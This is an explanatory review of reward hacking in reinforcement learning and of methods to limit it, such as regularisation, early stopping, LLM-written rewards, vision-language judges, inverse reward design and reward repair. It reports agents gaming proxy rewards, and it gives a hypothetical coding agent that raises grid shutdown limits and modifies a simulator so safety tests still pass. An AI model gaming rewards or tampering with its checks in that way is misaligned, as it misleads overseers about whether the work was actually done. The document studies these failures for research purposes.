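| Policy | In room 0, choose 0 | In room 0, choose 1 | In room 1, choose 0 | In room 1, choose 1 | Return |
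|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose room 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always choose room 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Four policies have 24 strict orderings, but Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce only 12 of them. The limit comes from the visit counts, where the average of the rows for "always choose room 0" and "always choose room 1" equals three-quarters of the row for staying put plus a quarter of the row for switching. The returns must satisfy the same equation under any reward, so no reward can rank both staying and switching above the other two policies.

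The reward in the table simplifies the ordering that runs, from worst to best, room 0, staying put, room 1 and switching. It ties the worst two and leaves the rest in order. A different reward could tie the best two, but none can tie the middle two without changing where the others rank. Because D is 2 here, no further non-trivial simplification is possible after one tie, and any reward that ties three of the policies ties all four.

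### Narrow tasks and broad values

A designer may want to reward a robot for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, without endangering anything else that people value. The narrow reward is then a proxy for a much broader one, and the main theorem implies that the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward function must encode broad human values or risk being hacked, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions.

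The theorem shows that no narrow reward is guaranteed to be safe to optimise. But it gives no reason to expect a broader reward to be safer, because a reward that captures nearly everything people value but gets one weight slightly wrong is also hackable. The definition doesn't distinguish between a robot that makes a little more noise while washing an extra plate and one that floods the house while doing so. Hackability therefore doesn't measure how much harm a proxy is likely to cause, which a designer needs to know when choosing between two imperfect proxies.

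Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry of their definition is a further problem. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would have a low proxy return and a very high true return. The proxy and true reward count as hackable because such a policy exists, even though training the robot to wash dishes would almost certainly never find it. Simple policies with low proxy return and high true return are more worrying. An agent might find one early in training, leading the designer to trust the proxy, and then move away from that policy as the proxy return rose.

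A hackable pair also does not always lead to hacking. Four of the nine faulty proxies that Pan and colleagues tested did not lower the true reward as agents improved. Skalse and colleagues suggest two ways of relaxing the definition. One would ignore reversals in which the true returns differ by less than a small amount. The other would count the reversals and weight them by how likely training is to encounter the policies involved.

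For now, Skalse and colleagues recommend using a reward to find a policy in a controlled setting and then checking that policy before deployment. They also suggest limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, for example through quantilisation, which picks at random from the top few per cent of policies instead of taking the best. Most later research has looked for limits of this kind that come with a guarantee.

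### Staying close to a reference policy

For a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how well any other policy does by the true reward. Let r be the correlation, and measure each gain in average reward over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

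χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. For each state and action, one squares the new policy's share of visits and divides by the base policy's share, then adds up the results and subtracts 1. Because of this division, situations that are rare under the base policy can count heavily. If human drivers spend 0.1% of their time stopped on a ramp and trained cars spend 10%, χ² is about 9.8, even if they drive identically the rest of the time. The theorem assumes that the new policy does only things the base policy sometimes does, because χ² would otherwise be infinite.

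Suppose r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.4 and χ² is 0.25. The true gain is then at least (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8, or 0.125. If the agent raises its proxy gain to 0.55 but χ² grows to 1, the bound falls to about −0.06 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². With the right penalty, the policy that scores best on this objective can't do worse than the base policy, because the base policy already achieves a bound of zero. They tested this on four control tasks, including a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives median true rewards over five runs.

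| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy with the penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all four tasks. It recovered most of the possible gain in the traffic and glucose tasks, but very little in the pandemic task. These results are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't identify that strength. The theorem gives a formula for the strength, but it depends on r, which the designer would have to estimate. The method also needs a base policy good enough to serve as a standard.

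A weaker reference policy may be enough if people can also compare behaviour. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the hand-written proxy and learn a correction to add to it. People state their preferences between runs of the agent trained on the current proxy and runs of the reference policy. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward for the worse run over raising it for the better one, on the assumption that most faulty proxies reward something too generously. In tests on reward-hacking benchmarks, this required far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

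### Stopping early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied how often optimising a proxy lowers the true reward. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. The researchers generated many small environments, including grids, trees and random ones, and drew a random true reward for each. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions, then optimised each proxy with increasing strength.

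In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose at first and then fell. Nearly all the reward pairs tested must have been hackable, so most hackable proxies did not produce this pattern. But the experiment used tiny environments and random rewards, unlike those designers write, so 19.3% is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

The same geometry that makes pairs hackable also explains why the true return can rise and then fall during training. In an invented example, a robot divides an hour between the attic and the kitchen and may leave some of it unused. A full hour is worth 1 in the attic and 3 in the kitchen, but the designer has swapped the two numbers in the proxy. At first the robot spends a tenth of the hour in each room, for a true return of 0.4. The proxy rises fastest if the robot adds three minutes in the attic for every minute in the kitchen. When the hour is full, the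 robot spends 0.7 of it in the attic and 0.3 in the kitchen, and the true return has risen to 1.6. Training then moves the kitchen time to the attic, which raises the proxy return from 2.4 to 3 and lowers the true return to 1.

Training did no harm until it reached a limit on what the robot could do and had to change direction. Karwowski and colleagues use this change of direction to decide when to stop. They treat each reward as a direction and assume that the designer knows an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training can continue as long as θ plus the angle between the direction of training and the proxy is less than 90 degrees. In the example, plotted on two axes, the two rewards are 53 degrees apart, and training moves at 63 degrees to the proxy once the hour is full. The sum is 116, so a designer who set θ at 53 would stop when the true return was 1.6.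 If the designer knew that the rewards were within 20 degrees of each other, the sum would be 83 and training could safely continue.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, this rule prevented every fall in the true return, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as the return could fall under any possible true reward within the bound, even if it would still rise under most of them. If the designer sets θ too low, the rule may offer no protection. They suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, and recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

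A small angle between two rewards does not by itself make a proxy safe. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the agent can reach a final goal with a very large reward M, but must then spend a long time in a common state, so its average reward is low. The proxy also gives a small reward to an instrumental goal, which matters only as a step towards the final one. By staying at the instrumental goal, the agent earns an average proxy reward of M/20, more than it would get by pursuing the final goal. The designer has confused how promising a state is with how good it is in itself, as did the designer who gave the cyclist a bonus for approaching the goal.

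### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a stronger conclusion than hackability by assuming more about the world. In its model, people care about several attributes and always want more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of them. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could sacrifice a little more of it to improve the proxy.

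Skalse et al. give the example of a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Each has a score, and the true value is the sum of the four scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. Optimising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement could first move all four to 5, which raises the total to 20. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are both 0. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

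In that example the loss is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, any change to the world, taken far enough, must become impossible or undesirable. This happens, for example, when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or takes more resources. Second, the attributes missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough. Both conditions are plausible for something like a community's well-being, but a cleaning robot that can at worst leave one room dirty does not meet the second.

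They also describe two ways to avoid the loss. If the agent holds every missing attribute constant, and the proxy is correct under that condition, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But that requires protecting things the designer hasn't listed. Alternatively, the designer can keep updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement at first if the agent works slowly enough between updates and sacrifices a missing attribute only when that raises the proxy. Without that last assumption, the agent might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the safest policy in the model is to switch it off immediately.

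### How much a safe reward must specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, concerns agents capable enough to find the best policy for any reward. Its theorems cover rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent reaches them. An untrained humanoid robot would probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something nobody could live in. In the paper, a result is catastrophic if its true value falls below a chosen threshold between the values of these two outcomes.

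It gives the example of a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the limits that trigger them and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid this trick, but the paper argues that a capable agent has too many others for anyone to list.

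The main theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D grows as the expected result of maximising an arbitrary reward falls further below the threshold. Dividing by p reflects the need for safe alternatives that the agent can reach. If the threshold is 0.5 and maximising an arbitrary reward would give about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must then contain at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes.

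That much information would fit in a small file. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the coding agent's proxy would need millions or billions of terabytes, because specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the proxy would have to cover a huge number of outcomes. But D concerns the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description of it. D reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. The claim that no designer could supply enough information therefore depends much more on their estimate than on the theorem.

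The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that a tidy kitchen is good gives no information about the same kitchen with one cup moved. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share the same reward. The minimum remains just as large if the agent can reach either all the outcomes in a group or none of them, as the paper assumes for the coding agent. If the groups are broad and a capable agent can nearly always reach some member of a safe group, p is close to 1 and the minimum becomes small. The argument therefore depends heavily on how well a reward generalises from one outcome to similar ones, and the paper leaves a fuller treatment of this to later research.

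Its last theorem is more encouraging. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy with a limited amount of optimisation does better on average than the best policy chosen without any information. The only condition is that some of the policies tied for best without information may turn out better than others. The proof keeps the agent close to those policies, much as Laidlaw and colleagues keep theirs close to a base policy. It shows that a suitable amount of optimisation exists but not how to find it. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues does provide a way, if the designer can say how far the proxy is from the true reward.

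## Letting language models or human judgements supply the reward

Limiting optimisation can contain the damage from a poor proxy, but it doesn't produce a better one. Designers now have several alternatives to writing the whole reward formula themselves. A language model can write the code, or a model trained on captioned pictures can score what the agent does. A designer can also write a formula and have an algorithm treat it as a first guess. All of these methods still need a person to supply something, often the same thing that made the formula hard to write.

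### A language model that writes the code

Eureka, which Ma and colleagues built around the language model GPT-4, automates the trial and error that most designers do by hand. A person supplies a sentence describing the task, the source code of the simulated environment without its reward, and a fitness function F that scores a trained policy. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Propose: the language model reads the code and writes 16 reward functions.
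2. Train: a standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
3. Evaluate: F scores the policies, and the system keeps the reward that produced the best one.
4. Revise: the language model sees that reward, with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The source code tells the model which variables exist, such as the positions of a robot hand's fingertips. The model writes 16 versions at once so that at least one is likely to run. If each version had a 50% chance of crashing, independently of the others, the chance that all 16 would crash is 1 in 65,536. A search lasts five rounds of 16 versions, so it trains 80 policies. Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task.

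The record in the last step gives the model more information than a single score would. Suppose a robot hand has to turn an object, and the reward has one term for the angle and another for keeping the fingertips close. If the closeness term reaches its maximum early and the angle term never rises, the angle term needs revising. In one example, the model made the angle term steeper, changed the formula for closeness and added a penalty for spinning too fast. When Ma and colleagues left out the record and showed the model only F, the average score on nine of their tasks fell by 28.6%.

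Eureka's rewards did at least as well as the task designers' own rewards on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks (83%). The training settings favoured the human rewards, because the designers had tuned the settings to suit them. But Eureka chose its rewards by testing dozens of candidates against the same F used in the comparison, and nobody knows how many versions the human designers tried.

Many of the winning rewards were very different from the human ones, and a few correlated negatively with them. When Ma and colleagues started the search from a human reward, the result outperformed both that reward and the one Eureka wrote without it. They suggest that designers generally know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. If so, the language model is choosing the formulas and weights, the part of the work that Booth and colleagues' experts found hard.

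It doesn't replace F. For many of these tasks, F was whether the robot had succeeded, which a simulator can check. For goals without such a test, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic record with a person's written comments. They trained a simulated humanoid to run this way, then showed 20 people videos of it beside the best runner from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the one trained with comments, although it was slower. Its gait was steadier, which the automatic score had not measured.

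### Six methods on the same tasks

Since Eureka, researchers have published many variations on this loop, usually with their own tasks and training settings. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs them under matched conditions, and compares six methods on 21 robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and nearly every search trained 40 policies. REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidate rewards instead of a single winner, was the strongest overall, and no other method consistently beat the rest.

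The researchers also tested 30 separate design choices by switching each one on in up to three of the methods, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model the last four turns of its own work
- giving it feedback in summarised form
- ranking candidates by whether the robot succeeded at the task
- evaluating each policy at the point in training where it earned the most from its own reward, instead of at the end.

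Many of the choices that made little difference were the researchers' own ideas, which suggests that people's intuitions about how to improve the loop may be about as unreliable as their intuitions about rewards. After trying 24 configurations on four tasks, the researchers then added five simple choices to an existing method. The resulting method and a close variant took the top two places, even when the researchers left out the tasks they had used for development.

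Later rounds improved the results less, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and these rounds mainly adjusted the weights. The rewards did not become more similar to the benchmark's own as the search went on, and similarity did not predict how well the policies performed. This fits Singh and colleagues' version of the reward design problem, in which a reward matters only through the policy it produces.

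### Bad rewards and bad scores

A reward that seems sensible can still be useless. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that wrote a reward for lifting a pot with two robot hands and included the pot's upward speed. Speed is relevant to lifting, but it changed so erratically while the hands were touching the pot that the agent learned nothing. For opening a pair of scissors, the model rewarded how open they were, and the agent collected the reward by holding them slightly open without finishing the task.

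Yang and colleagues counted both kinds of failure among the reward functions that Eureka and a later system, URDP, wrote for 20 simulated robot-hand tasks.

| System | Agent got no useful signal | Agent gamed the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

A reward can't fail in both ways, because the return stays near zero in one and climbs in the other. So nearly a third of Eureka's rewards failed in one of these ways, and about a sixth of URDP's. The researchers don't report how many rewards these percentages are based on. They also had an interest in the result, because they were proposing a rival method and two of them had worked on URDP. Their experiments used DeepSeek V3.2, and a stronger model might write fewer bad rewards.

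Their own method first learns, from experiments on other tasks, which reward terms affect success. It then gives the language model a map of these effects and asks for a reward without any rounds of revision. They tested the resulting rewards on recordings of people remotely controlling a real robot, with 25 successes and 25 failures for each of three tasks. Rewards written without the map gave the success a higher average reward than the failure in only 54% of success-failure pairs, close to chance, while rewards written with the map did so in 96.5%. A designer can run this check before any training, as with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

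In Eureka's loop, most bad rewards only waste computing time. The agent that holds the scissors slightly open gets a low score from F, so the system discards its reward. This doesn't work when F has the same kind of fault, as BIRD's human study found it sometimes did. Two people watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated how fully each had completed its task and how natural it looked, meaning how closely it matched how they expected the task to be done.

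The clearest failures came from two tasks in which a humanoid had to walk or crawl. The benchmark's own hand-written reward scored policies on posture and forward speed. Of 67 policies, 9 received more than 75% of the full reward, but all 9 flailed their way forward and the raters judged them unnatural. To check that the learning algorithm wasn't the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these scored about as well.

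In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, which is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

Both raters had co-written the paper, and they agreed less about naturalness than about completion. The verdict on the 9 humanoid policies is probably still right, because few people would call their movement walking. But nearly every humanoid clip got the lowest rating for naturalness, whatever its score, so the study doesn't show that higher scores made the movement worse. Across all the tasks, 75 clips had high ratings for completion, and only 11 of those looked unnatural. The humanoid results are best read as evidence about a hand-written reward that people had been using to measure success. A language model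 that searches for policies with a high score will find this sort of fault faster than a person would.

### Scoring a picture against a sentence

If the goal is a sentence, a model that understands both sentences and pictures might score the agent directly. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, a vector, and does the same for a sentence. Its training makes the two vectors point in similar directions when the sentence describes the image. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

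R(s) = (g · v) / (|g| |v|)

Here v is the vector for a picture of the current state, and g is the vector for the goal description, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A picture also contains things that have nothing to do with the goal. In an invented example with three numbers instead of hundreds, the goal is g = (0.6, 0.8, 0), where the first number reflects kneeling, the second the presence of a robot, and the third the background. A standing robot against a plain background gives (0, 1, 0), for a reward of 0.8. A kneeling robot against an odd background gives (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), for the same reward, so the agent would have no reason to kneel.

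To reduce this problem, Rocamonde and colleagues add a baseline sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Suppose the baseline's vector is (0, 1, 0). They draw a line from the baseline to the goal and move each picture's vector to the nearest point on that line, giving more reward the closer that point is to the goal. The standing robot still earns 0.8, because its picture's vector is at the baseline. The kneeling robot's vector lands nine-tenths of the way along the line and earns 0.998. Moving the vectors only part of the way towards the line usually worked best, since the line may leave out something relevant.

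With one sentence per task, a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses. It knelt, stood up, raised its arms, did the splits and sat in the lotus position in all 100 test runs. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of runs, and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One of the authors judged the runs, counting a run as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time. A formula for the lotus position would be tedious to write, so using a sentence instead saves real work. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) used CLIP to train a single agent on thousands of goals stated in language.

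The picture has to resemble the images the model was trained on. Rocamonde and colleagues couldn't train a successful agent on the standard version of the task where a car must climb a hill, which draws the hill as a bare line. When they added realistic textures, the agent succeeded every time with most settings of the baseline adjustment. Model size also mattered, as only the largest public version of CLIP gave rewards that could train the humanoid to hold the poses. They expected larger models to overcome most of the remaining limitations.

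Larger models should help with crossed arms, which are visible in the picture. But this reward scores one picture at a time, so it can't distinguish a backflip from a forward flip halfway round. A model that takes video as input can, and one of the six methods in BIRD, called RDA, uses one. RDA gives a recent vision-language model 20 frames from each run, and the model rates how far the robot got. The search has no access to the benchmark's score. RDA was competitive on simple tasks such as pressing a button, but its results were more erratic with the humanoids and on the tasks involving patients.

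Some of what matters in those tasks doesn't appear on video. People's ratings of completion closely followed the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was only 0.36 on the tasks with patients, where the arm often reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right spot. A force of 3 kilonewtons isn't visible on video either. A better model can't recover information that the frames don't contain, so *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends also giving the judge measurements such as speed. Someone then has to decide which measurements matter, which was also the first step in writing the formula.

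The judge was also least accurate on good policies. For high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human ratings differed by about 0.23. If this holds more generally, the ranking becomes less reliable as the policies improve. Any model's score is also still a proxy, so the theorem by Skalse and colleagues applies to it.

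### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the designer write the reward but change how the robot interprets it. In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for this behaviour and tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never thought about, so her formula has no sensible value for it. A robot that takes the formula literally may drive into the lava.

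Their method treats the formula as evidence about what Alice wants, as Ratner and colleagues' method does, and relies on it only for the maps she had in mind. Those maps had no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour there. Alice's formula is therefore not evidence for one over the other. The robot learns that she prefers dirt to grass but remains as uncertain about lava as before.

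The uncertainty has no effect if the robot maximises the average reward. Suppose the target is worth 20 points and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes 6 steps and crosses two squares of lava, while the route around the lava takes 10 steps. The robot considers three equally likely values for a square of lava.

| Route | Lava worth +5 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth −5 | Average | Worst case |
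|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 24 | 14 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| The way round | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the robot plans for the average case, it treats the lava as harmless and crosses it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the best worst-case outcome, which goes around the lava.

They tested inverse reward design on simulated maps where lava covered 5% of the ground. The robot largely avoided the lava when it had a separate sensor reading for each type of terrain. It also did well in a harder version where lava only showed up as an unusual pattern in 50 raw readings. All the methods did worse when the designer's reward used a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. A robot that took the formula literally did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. Inference was harder for inverse reward design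 because it was based on behaviour planned with the classifier's labels instead of the raw readings.

The same reasoning helped the robot avoid a form of reward hacking. In training, two sensors always agreed about the terrain, and Alice's formula used only one of them. On the test maps, one sensor read some squares as the target while the other read them as grass. Because a formula based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, the robot went to a target on which both agreed.

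Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a pot of gold, and they suggest that it should ask the designer instead. Their method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. If the robot sees terrain only as colour values, perhaps no simple weighting of those values matches what Alice wants. No people took part in the experiments, so the results don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the method assumes. The method does address one of the main difficulties of goals stated in words, which is that a designer can't list every condition in advance, but it requires the designer to say which situations the formula was meant for.

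### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Asking the designer is the basis of the method by which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repair a hand-written reward. The agent trains on

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where r_proxy is the reward the designer wrote and g is the correction. It starts at zero, and after each round in which people compare the agent's runs with a reference policy's, a neural network learns it anew from all the comparisons so far.

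The method penalises any correction to runs that the proxy already ranks properly. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward for the worse run over raising it for the better one. To see why, suppose a robot can deal with a dirty rug in three ways, and the proxy gives 10 points for hiding the dirt, 8 for vacuuming and 5 for sweeping. Vacuuming is really the best and hiding the worst. The agent learns to hide the dirt, the reference policy sweeps, and the person prefers sweeping. If the correction lowers hiding to 4, the next agent will vacuum. If it raises sweeping to 11, the next agent will sweep and may never try vacuuming.

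The approach depends on the proxy being right about most things. Suppose the robot could also steam-clean the rug, which is better still, but the proxy gives steam-cleaning only 2 points. Once the agent vacuums, the person prefers its runs to the reference policy's and the proxy also scores them higher, so nothing prompts a further correction.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering tasks, using proxy rewards known to cause reward hacking. Most of the reference policies imitated demonstrations or past decisions, and none was especially good. In all four tasks, the repaired reward produced a better policy than the reference. It also matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. After two rounds of repair, it beat them all in every task except traffic, where learning from scratch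 did equally well.

Learning the reward from scratch went wrong with the tomatoes. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward gave points whenever the agent stepped onto a square with a tomato plant, because people prefer runs that visit more plants. The true reward counts only the first visit to each plant, but the agent stayed at one plant and kept collecting points. This reward, learned from human judgement, failed in the same way as the hand-written bonus that sent the cyclist round in circles.

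In these experiments, a program stood in for people and sampled its answers from the true reward. That made the study practical, since each round used 361 comparisons for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the pandemic. At a minute per comparison, a person would need 104 hours for each pandemic round. The backflip needed about 900 comparisons in total, but those clips lasted a second or two, while the program here compared whole runs or, for glucose, thirds of a run. Judging which of two pandemic policies went better is also much harder than judging which clip looks more like a backflip, and experts might well disagree.

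Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy, assuming that people judge without error and compare every possible pair of runs. Even with the repaired reward, performance in the glucose task eventually got worse when training continued for longer than it had during the repair.

### Choosing who supplies the reward

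| Method | What the designer no longer has to do | What a person still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes the code | Choose the terms, formulas and weights | A score for trained policies, or comments on them |
| A vision-language model scores pictures or video | Write a formula | A sentence, and a view in which success is visible |
| Inverse reward design | Foresee every situation | A written reward, the situations it was meant for, and a set of possible true rewards |
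| Reward repair | Get the formula right at the start | A written reward, a reference policy and many comparisons |

The case for using language models to write rewards is strongest when success is easy to test but the test alone gives too little signal to learn from. For example, a simulator can check whether a robot hand has turned a cup, and Eureka can search for a dense reward that trains the hand to do it. The language model writes the reward that guides learning, and the existing test evaluates the result. No such test exists for "walk naturally", so the search will only be as good as the measure used in its place.

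Human comparisons and vision-language models do address evaluation, but they suit goals that people recognise on sight, such as a backflip or a lotus position, much better than goals that depend on forces, costs or delayed consequences. None of the methods determines whose interests should count. A designer who replaces a formula with comparisons has to choose who makes them, and those people's preferences may conflict or even form a cycle.

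Writing the reward by hand is better in several situations. If the goal has an exact test that the agent can pass often enough to learn from, a learned judge can only add errors. If each training run is slow or takes place on a real machine, searching through 40 or 80 policies may be impractical. With a short formula, the designer can also work out on paper how many crashes the reward would allow, which nobody can do with a neural network. This is also possible with code from a language model, provided that someone reads it.

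These options also combine well. Eureka did best when it started from a human reward, and reward repair requires one. A designer might write the terms that depend on measurements and leave the rest to people or models. For the robot that scratches an itch, a penalty for pressing harder than a safe limit takes one line of code, and a judge watching the video could not have supplied it.
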